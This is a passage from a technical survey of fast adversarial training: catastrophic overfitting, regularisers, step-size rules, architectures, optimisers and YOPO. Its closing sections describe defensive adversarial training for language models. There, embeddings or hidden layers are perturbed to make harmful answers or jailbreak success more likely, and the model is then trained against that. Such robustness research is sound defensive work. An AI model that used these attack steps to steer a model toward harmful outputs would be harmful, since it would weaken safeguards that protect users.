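Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. The random offset and the step partly cancel, and clipping removes some of the rest, so with a budget of 8/255 a typical pixel value changes by only about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 did almost as well as FGSM with a random start, reaching 45.4% robust accuracy compared with 45.6%, with training stopped early in both cases to avoid a collapse.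 *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise reports no collapse with FGSM steps of 4/255. But a random start only postpones the collapse to larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it worked up to 9/255 but left 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that longer perturbations can also prevent the collapse. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to twice the perturbation budget, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip the result. With a budget of 8/255, a typical pixel value changes by about 12/255, far more than with a random start. Shorter perturbations therefore cannot fully explain how the collapse is prevented.

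Leaving out the clipping is important because, when the noise is large, clipping removes much of the FGSM step and leaves a mostly random perturbation. De Jorge and colleagues also plotted the loss around images after training and found that it was distorted after FGSM training, with or without a random start, but not after N-FGSM. Strong noise thus seems to keep the loss close to linear without an explicit penalty. N-FGSM is also about three times as fast as training with a penalty on gradient alignment.

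### Penalties on gradient size, curvature and non-linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to FGSM training for every change in the gradient's direction:

$$\lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty ignores the gradient's length. Minimising it means differentiating an input gradient with respect to the weights, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. GradAlign also needs adversarial examples to work, because the penalty by itself added little robustness.

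At a perturbation budget of 16/255, models trained using FGSM with a random start had 0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 28.9% for FGSM with GradAlign and 33.2% for 10-step PGD training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy with GradAlign fell to 20.6%. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.5% with GradAlign and 42.8% with a random start.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM training with two older penalties. One is the squared length of the input gradient. The other, curvature regularisation (CURE), penalises the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image:

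$$\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2.$$

CURE responds to changes in both length and direction. The three penalties gave these accuracies under 50-step PGD:

| Penalty added to FGSM training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |

At the larger budget, results with the gradient-length penalty varied by about 11 percentage points between runs, so keeping the gradient small did not reliably keep its direction stable.

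Another group of penalties measures how far the loss under a perturbation $\delta$ departs from its linear approximation,

$$\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

For the single neuron, this error is 0.010. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches over several steps for the perturbation with the largest error, so it takes about as much computation as PGD training. Its 2-step version reached 44.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but this result used a larger network and a different strong attack, so it is not directly comparable with those in the table.

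Li and Yu's method, SEAT, reduces the computation needed for the penalty by using a single-step perturbation. Training took 1.5 minutes per pass, compared with 1.3 for plain FGSM. In their theoretical argument, Li and Yu neglect the higher-order terms of the loss, which are the terms that grow during a collapse, so the case for SEAT depends on its experimental results.

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign by aligning the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment, and the added noise was enough to prevent the collapse. This agrees with de Jorge and colleagues' result.

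GradAlign may also depend on careful tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse even at 32/255, although a small $\lambda$ failed at 16/255. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that GradAlign collapsed at 16/255 in all three runs.

### Choosing the step size from the curvature

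Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, leaves the loss function alone and adjusts the attack. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $p = \text{sign}(g)$ the attack direction and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. After a step of size $\alpha$, the loss is approximately

$$L + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^\top H p.$$

If the loss curves downwards along $p$, this expression has a peak at $\alpha = \|g\|_1/(-p^\top H p)$. Calculating $H$ would be too expensive, but a second input gradient $g'$, taken after a step of size $\alpha_0$, provides the missing term, because $p^\top g' \approx \|g\|_1 + \alpha_0\, p^\top H p$. The best step size is then

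$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If the gradient has not changed, $r$ is 1 and the formula sets no limit, so SORA uses its maximum step size of twice the budget. With the paper's $\alpha_0 = 0.02$, the step size is about 10/255 at $r = 0.5$ and 5/255 at $r = 0$.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because it comes from the same backward pass as the weight update. SORA averages $r$ over earlier batches and uses that average for the next batch. It then draws a separate random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for every colour value.

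On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training, so it amounted to random noise plus random steps of up to 16/255. This resembles N-FGSM more than a second-order attack. But on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. AutoAttack accuracy on PathMNIST at 8/255 was 35.5% with SORA and only 1.9% with N-FGSM, although N-FGSM works on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, the figures were 18.6% with SORA and 15.5% with N-FGSM.

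The cosine similarity between the two gradients also provides an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM attacks visibly diverged from accuracy against PGD attacks.

### Resetting the weights to their running average

The averaged weights stayed robust during the collapse, so Pan proposed returning to them when robustness drops. After every pass, the training program measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 percentage points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their running average.

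Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan therefore applied it to a stronger single-step method that also penalises differences between the clean and adversarial logits. Two of this method's four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without resets, but none collapsed with them, and the four runs with resets averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

But only one of the four runs triggered a reset. One of the two random seeds that had collapsed without the safeguard survived with it without a reset, so chance differences between runs explain part of the improvement. The evidence is stronger in the run that did trigger resets, where raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one pass and lowered the final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate as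 high as 53%.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Li and Yu trained the single-step methods for 30 to 80 passes, while Pan used results from a published benchmark with 100 passes of training. The benchmark uses the weights with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so plain FGSM does not score zero there.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, Li and Yu | Minutes per pass, Li and Yu | AutoAttack accuracy, Pan |
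|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 1.3 | 37.3% |
| FGSM with random start | 41.5% | 1.3 | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM | – | – | 47.8% |
| GradAlign | 44.1% | 3.3 | 48.0% |
| SEAT | 44.3% | 1.5 | – |
| Pan's method with resets | – | – | 50.5% |
| PGD | 43.4% | 5.4 | 44.3% |
| PGD with averaged weights | – | – | 50.5% |

A full run of Pan's method took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about 2 hours for PGD. Averaging the weights improved PGD training by six points, more than the gap between most of the single-step methods that avoid collapse. Comparisons between single-step and PGD training therefore depend heavily on whether both use averaging.

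### Why the network stops being linear

FGSM stops finding harmful inputs because the loss is no longer locally linear, and the success of GradAlign supports this explanation. It does not explain why training moves the weights to where the loss is so curved.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the loss of robustness to one filter in a convolutional network with a single layer of four filters, trained with a perturbation size of 10/255. The filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and its weights kept growing. Slight noise in the image then switched on many of the filter's ReLUs, which changed the input gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

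Zhao and colleagues instead compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the training images that a network learns to associate with a label. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network could learn to recognise this information and classify FGSM images correctly without becoming robust. That would explain why collapsed networks are often more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

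To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues tracked the average perturbation for each class and added a penalty that discourages such shared patterns. At 16/255, this prevented the collapse of FGSM training with random starts, and final AutoAttack accuracy was 14.8% instead of 0%. They also found that collapsed networks have a few weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalising these outliers also prevented the collapse and gave a final accuracy of 15.7%, but an ordinary penalty on all squared weights did not prevent it.

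One of their measurements fits the shortcut explanation poorly. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. If the collapsed network were using the perturbations to identify labels, one would expect the classes to be easier to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class-specific pattern is only a weak part of each perturbation.

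Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the whole path, but 69–77% of the PGD accuracy disappeared. Because the loss has almost no slope in that direction, gradient descent does little to push the weights back.

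If the network learns a shortcut, its training loss should fall during the collapse, whereas if the weights merely drift, the loss should hardly change. The doubling of FGSM accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run supports the shortcut explanation, as does the fall in FGSM loss in their single-layer network. Pan's flat path supports drift, but Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets targets below full confidence. At the strength Pan used, smoothing keeps the loss above roughly 1.4 even for ideal predictions. If the measured loss includes smoothing, a change of a few percent could be a sizeable part of the improvement still available.

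Pan's failed attempt to rescue plain FGSM training also counts against purely random drift. Random movements would largely cancel in a running average, but Pan concludes that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that shifts the average too. The path measurements come from this same kind of training, so something in it appears to push the weights towards collapse, even if only weakly.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes the collapse to isotropic features, which have no preferred direction, in the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how training on one image changes the predictions for others. Neither account rules out a shortcut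 or a drift as the cause.

### No established link to gradient size across layers

Catastrophic overfitting is an instability in the direction of the input gradient between nearby inputs. None of the studies above links it to gradient size across layers, and several results suggest that vanishing or exploding gradients are not needed to cause it. It occurs in a network with a single convolutional layer and in residual networks, whose shortcuts keep gradients from vanishing. GradAlign prevents it without controlling the gradient's length.

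One remedy, ZeroGrad, does use gradient size, but only to compare pixels. It ignores the smallest components of the input gradient, which FGSM would otherwise give the same full step as the largest. Teymourian and colleagues tested ZeroGrad, and Pan lists its AutoAttack accuracy as 45.9% at 8/255, with large differences between runs.

Pan also measured where in the network the weights had changed. Eight groups of weights in the later convolutional layers accounted for 58% of the squared change. Restoring the most changed groups to their earlier values raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%. Accuracy had been 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was spread widely. These weight measurements do not show how gradients changed from layer to layer.

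A formula from Teymourian and colleagues gives the closest theoretical connection. For a small step $\alpha$ in direction $p$, the cosine between the gradients before and after the step satisfies

$$1 - \cos(g, g') \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $(Hp)_\perp$ is the part of $Hp$ at right angles to $g$. At a fixed curvature, halving the input gradient makes the change of direction four times as large by this measure. But multiplying the whole loss by a constant scales $H$ and $g$ equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. Gradients that vanish with depth could make the direction less stable only if they shrank faster than the curvature, which none of these studies measured.

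## Architecture and optimiser choices for stable adversarial training

Large adversarially trained networks almost always have shortcut connections and normalisation layers, which normally keep gradients from vanishing with depth. Their robustness still depends on where the network is wide or deep, which activation function it uses, which optimiser trains it and where the attacker's perturbation enters. Few studies of these choices measured gradients. The best evidence that better gradients help comes from an experiment that changed the activation function only in the backward pass.

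### Where extra depth and width help

A WideResNet is a residual network with many more channels per layer than usual. The standard version for adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10, has 34 layers and ten times the original width. It has three stages of five blocks each, and the image resolution falls from one stage to the next.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each of a network's three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. Networks with about 20 million weights differed by up to 6 percentage points in accuracy under 20-step PGD, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The five best networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best network, with 9, 7 and 1 blocks, had half as many weights as the standard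 network, which ranked 45th.

Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. A network with width factors of 10, 10 and 4 and 17 million weights reached about the same robust accuracy as the best network from the depth search. Removing the last stage lowered robust accuracy by two points compared with the standard network, so the last stage needs some capacity, but less than usual.

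To compare networks of similar size, Huang and colleagues doubled all three widths of the narrowed network and called the result WideResNet-34-R. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than that of a uniformly wide network under four training methods. On the RobustBench leaderboard, its best version scores 61.6% without weight averaging and 62.5% with it, a gain of 0.9 points, which is about as much as the gain from redistributing weights within the network.

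Huang and colleagues explain the benefit through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a fully connected network with random weights, they bound its expected value by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. They conclude that wider and deeper networks are less stable. But the bound grows with width only if $\sigma_j$ stays fixed. With He initialisation, $\sigma_j = \sqrt{2/h}$ in a network of constant width $h$, so every factor is $2\sqrt{2}$ and the width cancels. Over thirty layers the bound still grows to about 35 trillion, while the mean squared gradient doesn't grow at all. The bound therefore says little about the gradients in training.

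Measurements on trained networks support the explanation better. Huang and colleagues attacked test images and divided the change in the logits by the change in the input. When they shrank the network's last stage, this ratio fell and predictions became more stable. Shrinking the second stage also lowered the ratio for the whole network but did not improve robustness, so a network with a low ratio also needs enough capacity to fit the attacked images. Rescaling the logits also changes the ratio without changing the predicted labels.

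Reduced overfitting could account for part of the gain. With TRADES, robust accuracy fell 3.4 points from the best to the last checkpoint in the uniformly wide network and 2.6 points in the redesigned one. With ordinary PGD training, however, it fell slightly more in the redesigned network.

Vanishing gradients are an unlikely explanation because the main experiments used residual networks. The same rule raised the AutoAttack accuracy of VGG-11, a plain network, from 39.8% to 40.7% with 37% fewer weights, but its 11 layers are too few for a strong test of that explanation. Huang and colleagues' main experiments do not include each layer's weight gradient, so they cannot show whether the redesign changed it.

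The pattern also holds in networks with four stages, where *RobArch* (2023) found the best results with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks. Depth itself is not harmful. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 39.4% by replacing ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-152. This fits Huang and colleagues' rule, because ResNet-152 adds blocks only to the two middle stages, not the last.

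### The most robust networks on CIFAR-10

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest result that no stronger attack is known to have lowered. (Their detailed results list 74.94%.) Their model, ViT-L/2, is a vision transformer with 302 million weights and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches, here 2 × 2 pixels, and its attention layers let each patch use information from all the others.

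RobustBench does not list this model. Its top entry is a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A modified version of that network, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack with an approximate backward pass lowered this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score.

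All these networks trained on images from diffusion models, which generate them by gradually removing noise. The table, based on figures from Wu and colleagues and RobustBench, separates the effects of architecture, data and training time.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.7% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.1% |
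| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 6,000 | 72.5% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | over 302 million | 300 million | 10,000 | 73.7% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 75.0% |

The smaller transformer had a third as many weights as the WideResNet and, with the same generated images and number of epochs, beat it by only 0.6 points. Training the larger transformer for five times as long added 2.8 points.

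Data had a much larger effect than either. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 trained without additional data at 57.1%, more than 13 points below the one trained with 50 million generated images, although the two also differ in training method. In Wu and colleagues' tests of ViT-B/2, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% without generated images to 73.8% when they made up 90% of the training data.

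Diffusion models can also provide an additional training signal through their internal representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that this raises clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A better architecture may therefore account for only a small part of a new record. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws, which predict robustness from model size, data size and image quality, suggest that robustness under current techniques would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation.

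### Batch statistics for clean and adversarial images

Batch normalisation can cause problems when a mini-batch mixes clean and adversarial images. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. In an equal mixture, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 1.41. After normalisation, the clean images have a mean of −0.71 and the adversarial ones 0.71, instead of the intended 0. If the network later receives only one kind of image, its signals are systematically too low or too high.

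Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille studied this problem on ImageNet in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (2019). Removing the clean images from the training data of a network with batch normalisation raised its robust accuracy by 18.3 percentage points. They then put the clean images back but gave each group its own normalisation layers:

1. Generate an adversarial version of every image in the mini-batch.
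2. Run the clean images through the network, using the first set of normalisation layers.
3. Run the adversarial images through the same convolutional weights, using the second set.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Using separate statistics for clean and adversarial images made the network much more robust than training on the mixture with shared statistics. But the operator has to choose one set when using the network, because nobody can know in advance whether an image is adversarial.

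Xie and Yuille attribute the gain to the difference between the distributions of clean and adversarial images. Their explanation doesn't involve vanishing or exploding gradients. Standard PGD training avoids mixing the two distributions because it uses only adversarial images for the weight update.

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Angus Galloway and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduced accuracy under small adversarial perturbations and random noise by double-digit percentages on five datasets. Replacing it with weight decay removed the link between vulnerability and input dimension. They consider their results consistent with Yang and colleagues' proof that batch normalisation makes gradients explode in plain networks.

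The connection is plausible, but Yang and colleagues' result applies to random weights, and the growth largely disappears in residual networks. A trained network can also have a large input gradient because its logits are large. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to track the ratio of the margin to its input gradient during training, with and without normalisation.

Galloway and colleagues mainly compared ordinarily trained networks, so their results do not show that adversarial training works better without batch normalisation. WideResNets use batch normalisation and held the CIFAR-10 record for years. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, but they differ from WideResNets in so many other ways that their higher accuracy is not evidence against batch normalisation.

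### Smoother activation functions

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so a tiny change in an image can abruptly change the gradient. Xie, Tan and colleagues tested whether this hurts adversarial training by computing the backward pass as if the network used a smooth approximation, parametric softplus:

$$f(z) = \tfrac{1}{10}\log(1+e^{10z}), \qquad f'(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10z}}.$$

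At $z = -0.1$, the slope of this function is 0.27 instead of 0, and at $z = 0.1$ it is 0.73 instead of 1. The forward pass still used ReLU, so the network could represent exactly the same functions as before. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet using a single-step attack with a random start and a budget of 4/255, and tested it with 200-step PGD:

| Smooth gradient used for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
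|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding the adversarial images | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients improved both the attack and the weight update in adversarial training, but helped the weight update more. The smooth gradient strengthened a single-step attack, lowering an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%. Using two attack steps with the ordinary gradient improved robustness by only 0.6 points, so more computation could provide part of the same benefit. Training for twice as long lowered the training loss but reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

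If a neuron's weighted sums have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared slope is 0.50 for ReLU and about 0.46 for the smooth version. With the same weights, the smooth backward pass therefore shrinks gradients slightly more at each layer, so this improvement cannot come from preventing gradients from vanishing with depth. It more likely comes from a gradient that changes less abruptly between nearby inputs and nearby weights, though Xie and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment.

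Using a smooth function in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy further, to 38.7% with parametric softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. ResNet-50 with SiLU was more robust than the three times deeper ResNet-152 with ReLU, which reached 39.4%.

These functions also differ from ReLU in how they respond to negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU to isolate the effect of smoothness. Like ReLU, it is zero for negative inputs, but its slope for positive ones is $\alpha z/(1+\alpha z)$. It reached 40.3%. The network learns $\alpha$, which has to start high (400 in their experiments) or gradients vanish early in training. At $z = 0.1$, the slope is 0.98 with $\alpha = 400$ but only 0.09 with $\alpha = 1$. A smooth activation function can therefore cause vanishing gradients if it is too flat.

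Another test used ELU, an activation function which has a setting that can introduce a kink at zero. Accuracy fell from 41.1% without the kink to 33.2% with the largest kink. A version that stays smooth at every setting lost at most 0.5 points.

Smoothness explains the ImageNet results well, but it did not always help on CIFAR-10. Replacing ReLU with softplus raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points, and GELU raised it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU made the network much less robust. Training error was also higher than with ReLU, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so overfitting was not the cause. Xie and colleagues did not explain the drop, but they suggest that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings.

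### Classifying by distance

The last layer may also affect robustness. It usually computes each logit as a product of the image's features and a list of weights. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, instead compares the features with a typical example of each class and picks the nearest. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy much higher under a gradient-based attack. Wang argues that when the features change, distances change proportionally less than products. The drawback is that distances also respond less to real differences between classes.

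Wang found that the features in a trained ResNet-50 were almost at right angles to the weights of the wrong classes, so those logits are close to zero and even a small change is large relative to them. A weakness of the argument is that the predicted label depends on differences between logits, not on relative changes. The attack in the ResNet-34 comparison also relied on gradients, so some of the apparent robustness could be gradient masking.

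Wang's final design combines both kinds of classifier and is meant for networks that are already adversarially trained. Wang acknowledges that it contains a discrete choice that makes ordinary gradient attacks unreliable, and therefore also attacks several substitute models, including the original classifier, to test whether the resulting images fool the final design.

### Optimisers, clipping and pretraining for transformers

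Transformers are sensitive to the choice of optimiser. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), clean accuracy reached 75.1%. With the Lion optimiser it reached 94.4%, and AutoAttack accuracy was 71.3%. A WideResNet-28-10 scored about the same with either optimiser, at 67.4% with Lion and 67.3% with SGD.

Lion keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and combines it with the current gradient $g$:

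$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda\theta\big), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g.$$

Apart from the weight decay term $\lambda\theta$, Lion moves every weight by the learning rate $\eta$, however small its gradient is, just as FGSM moves every input component by a fixed amount. Layers whose gradients differ a thousandfold in size therefore still receive equally large updates.

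Large differences in gradient size between layers could therefore explain why Lion worked and SGD failed, but Wu and colleagues did not measure them. They took the SGD learning rate from a recipe for WideResNets, so SGD may also have failed because it was poorly tuned.

Lion also made training unstable on the WideResNet with the settings that worked for transformers, until Wu and colleagues halved the learning rate $\eta$ and doubled the weight decay $\lambda$. These changes left the decay applied at each step, $\eta\lambda$, the same, so the smaller steps fixed the problem.

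Yichuan Mo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SGD in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), finding that adversarially training vision transformers required both SGD and pretraining, in which the network first learns from a large separate dataset. Wu and colleagues' recipe relies on 50 million generated images instead. SGD may be enough after pretraining because the network already has useful features in every layer and needs smaller changes. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the layers' gradients in the two settings.

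Transformer training commonly includes gradient clipping and warmup, which starts with a small learning rate and raises it over the first steps. In adversarial training, both affect only the weight update. Clipping can stop a mini-batch of unusually damaging adversarial images from moving the weights too far. It does less with Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, so clipping only changes how much each mini-batch counts in that average. Warmup limits the early updates with any optimiser, but it does not replace gradually raising the perturbation budget, as Liu and colleagues found with convolutional networks.

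Wu and colleagues did not test clipping or warmup separately, so their results do not show how much either contributes. Such a test would need runs with and without each technique, a tuned learning rate for every run and a record of each layer's gradient.

Mo and colleagues also improved robustness by randomly blocking the gradient through some attention blocks during adversarial training. Each attention block has a shortcut around it, so blocking its branch replaces the factor $I + G$ with $I$ in the product of Jacobians used in the backward pass. Another technique, developed for convolutional networks, computes the full product, but less often.

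### Reusing the later layers' gradient

By the chain rule, the input gradient is the product of the first layer's Jacobian and everything behind it:

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top p, \qquad p = \nabla_{a_1} L = J_2^\top J_3^\top \cdots J_d^\top\, \nabla_{a_d} L.$$

PGD recomputes both parts at every step, even though nearly all the work goes into $p$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, save this work by keeping $p$ fixed for several steps. Their method, YOPO-$m$-$n$, trains on a mini-batch as follows:

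1. Run a full forward and backward pass on the perturbed images, and store $p$.
2. Move the perturbation along $J_1^\top p$ and keep it within the budget. Do this $n$ times, recomputing only the first layer.
3. Repeat both steps $m$ times, adding up weight gradients from the perturbed images along the way.
4. Update the weights with the sum.

YOPO-5-3 changes the perturbation 15 times but needs only five full passes. With $n = 1$ it is nearly the same as the method of Shafahi and colleagues, which reuses each backward pass for the weights and the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

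| Training method | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-step PGD | 39.2% | 1,134 |
| 5-step PGD | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| 10-step PGD | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Shafahi and colleagues' method, 8 repeats | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 48.0% | 476 |

Training with YOPO-5-3 took less than a fifth as long as training with 10-step PGD, but much of the saving came from a shorter schedule. Zhang and colleagues used 40 passes through the data for YOPO and 105 for PGD. Per pass, YOPO was only about 2.2 times as fast. The shorter schedule may also have reduced overfitting, which would help explain why a ResNet-18 trained with YOPO-5-3 was three points more robust than one trained with 10-step PGD.

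YOPO also remains robust under stronger attacks. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.8%, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 41.5% for Shafahi and colleagues' method.

Fixing $p$ is accurate only if the later layers' gradient changes little as the perturbation changes, which is similar to the condition for single-step training. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) therefore treats YOPO as gradient descent with inexact gradients and proves that it converges. If the first layer is a convolution without an activation function, $J_1$ is constant too. All $n$ first-layer steps then go in the same direction, and three steps of 2/255 amount to one of 6/255, apart from the limits set by the perturbation budget. YOPO-5-3 would then resemble 5-step PGD with larger steps.

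YOPO does not protect against vanishing gradients, because $p$ still contains the Jacobians of all the later layers. If their product rounds to zero, every step that reuses $p$ fails. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and training time, but did not report how quickly $p$ changed.

### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

Text consists of discrete units, or tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by 3%. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which can be changed by any amount. A survey by Zhao and colleagues describes an adversarial training method that perturbs the embeddings of pretrained language models such as BERT. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues used the same idea to make chatbots resist harmful requests in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). In outline, training on one harmful request works like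 this:

1. Convert the request into embeddings and add a small perturbation.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss for a harmful answer with respect to the embeddings.
3. Move the perturbation so that the harmful answer becomes more likely, keep it within the budget and repeat.
4. Update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely under this perturbation, and train on ordinary requests as well so that the model stays useful.

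Attacking the embeddings takes orders of magnitude less computation than attacking the text itself, which requires trying many replacement tokens at every step. In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, adversarial training with embedding attacks also made the models much more resistant to attacks that change the text. The gradient still passes back through every layer of the transformer, so this method makes training faster but doesn't make the gradients more stable.

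Latent adversarial training perturbs a hidden layer instead. If the perturbation enters after layer $k$, the attack needs only

$$\nabla_{a_k} L = J_{k+1}^\top \cdots J_d^\top\, \nabla_{a_d} L,$$

which contains $d-k$ Jacobians instead of $d$. Suppose each layer multiplies the gradient's length by 1.1. Over 32 layers it grows 21-fold, but an attack on layer 16 sees only a 4.6-fold increase. The weight update gains nothing from this, because the gradients for the first layers still pass back through all the layers above them.

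The technique was first used on images. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained to resist changes to the input were still very sensitive to small changes in their hidden layers, and continued training them against such changes. RobustBench lists the paper's network at 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, five points above Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture, though the two also differ in other training details.

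In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained language models against perturbations to their hidden layers that made a specific harmful behaviour more likely. The trained models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than models trained with a strong method based on text attacks, and the training took orders of magnitude less computation.

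The perturbation budget for attacks on a hidden layer is difficult to choose. Some hidden perturbations may not correspond to any possible text, so training against them could waste capacity. Real inputs may also change the hidden layer's activations by more than the budget allows, since the early layers can amplify small differences.

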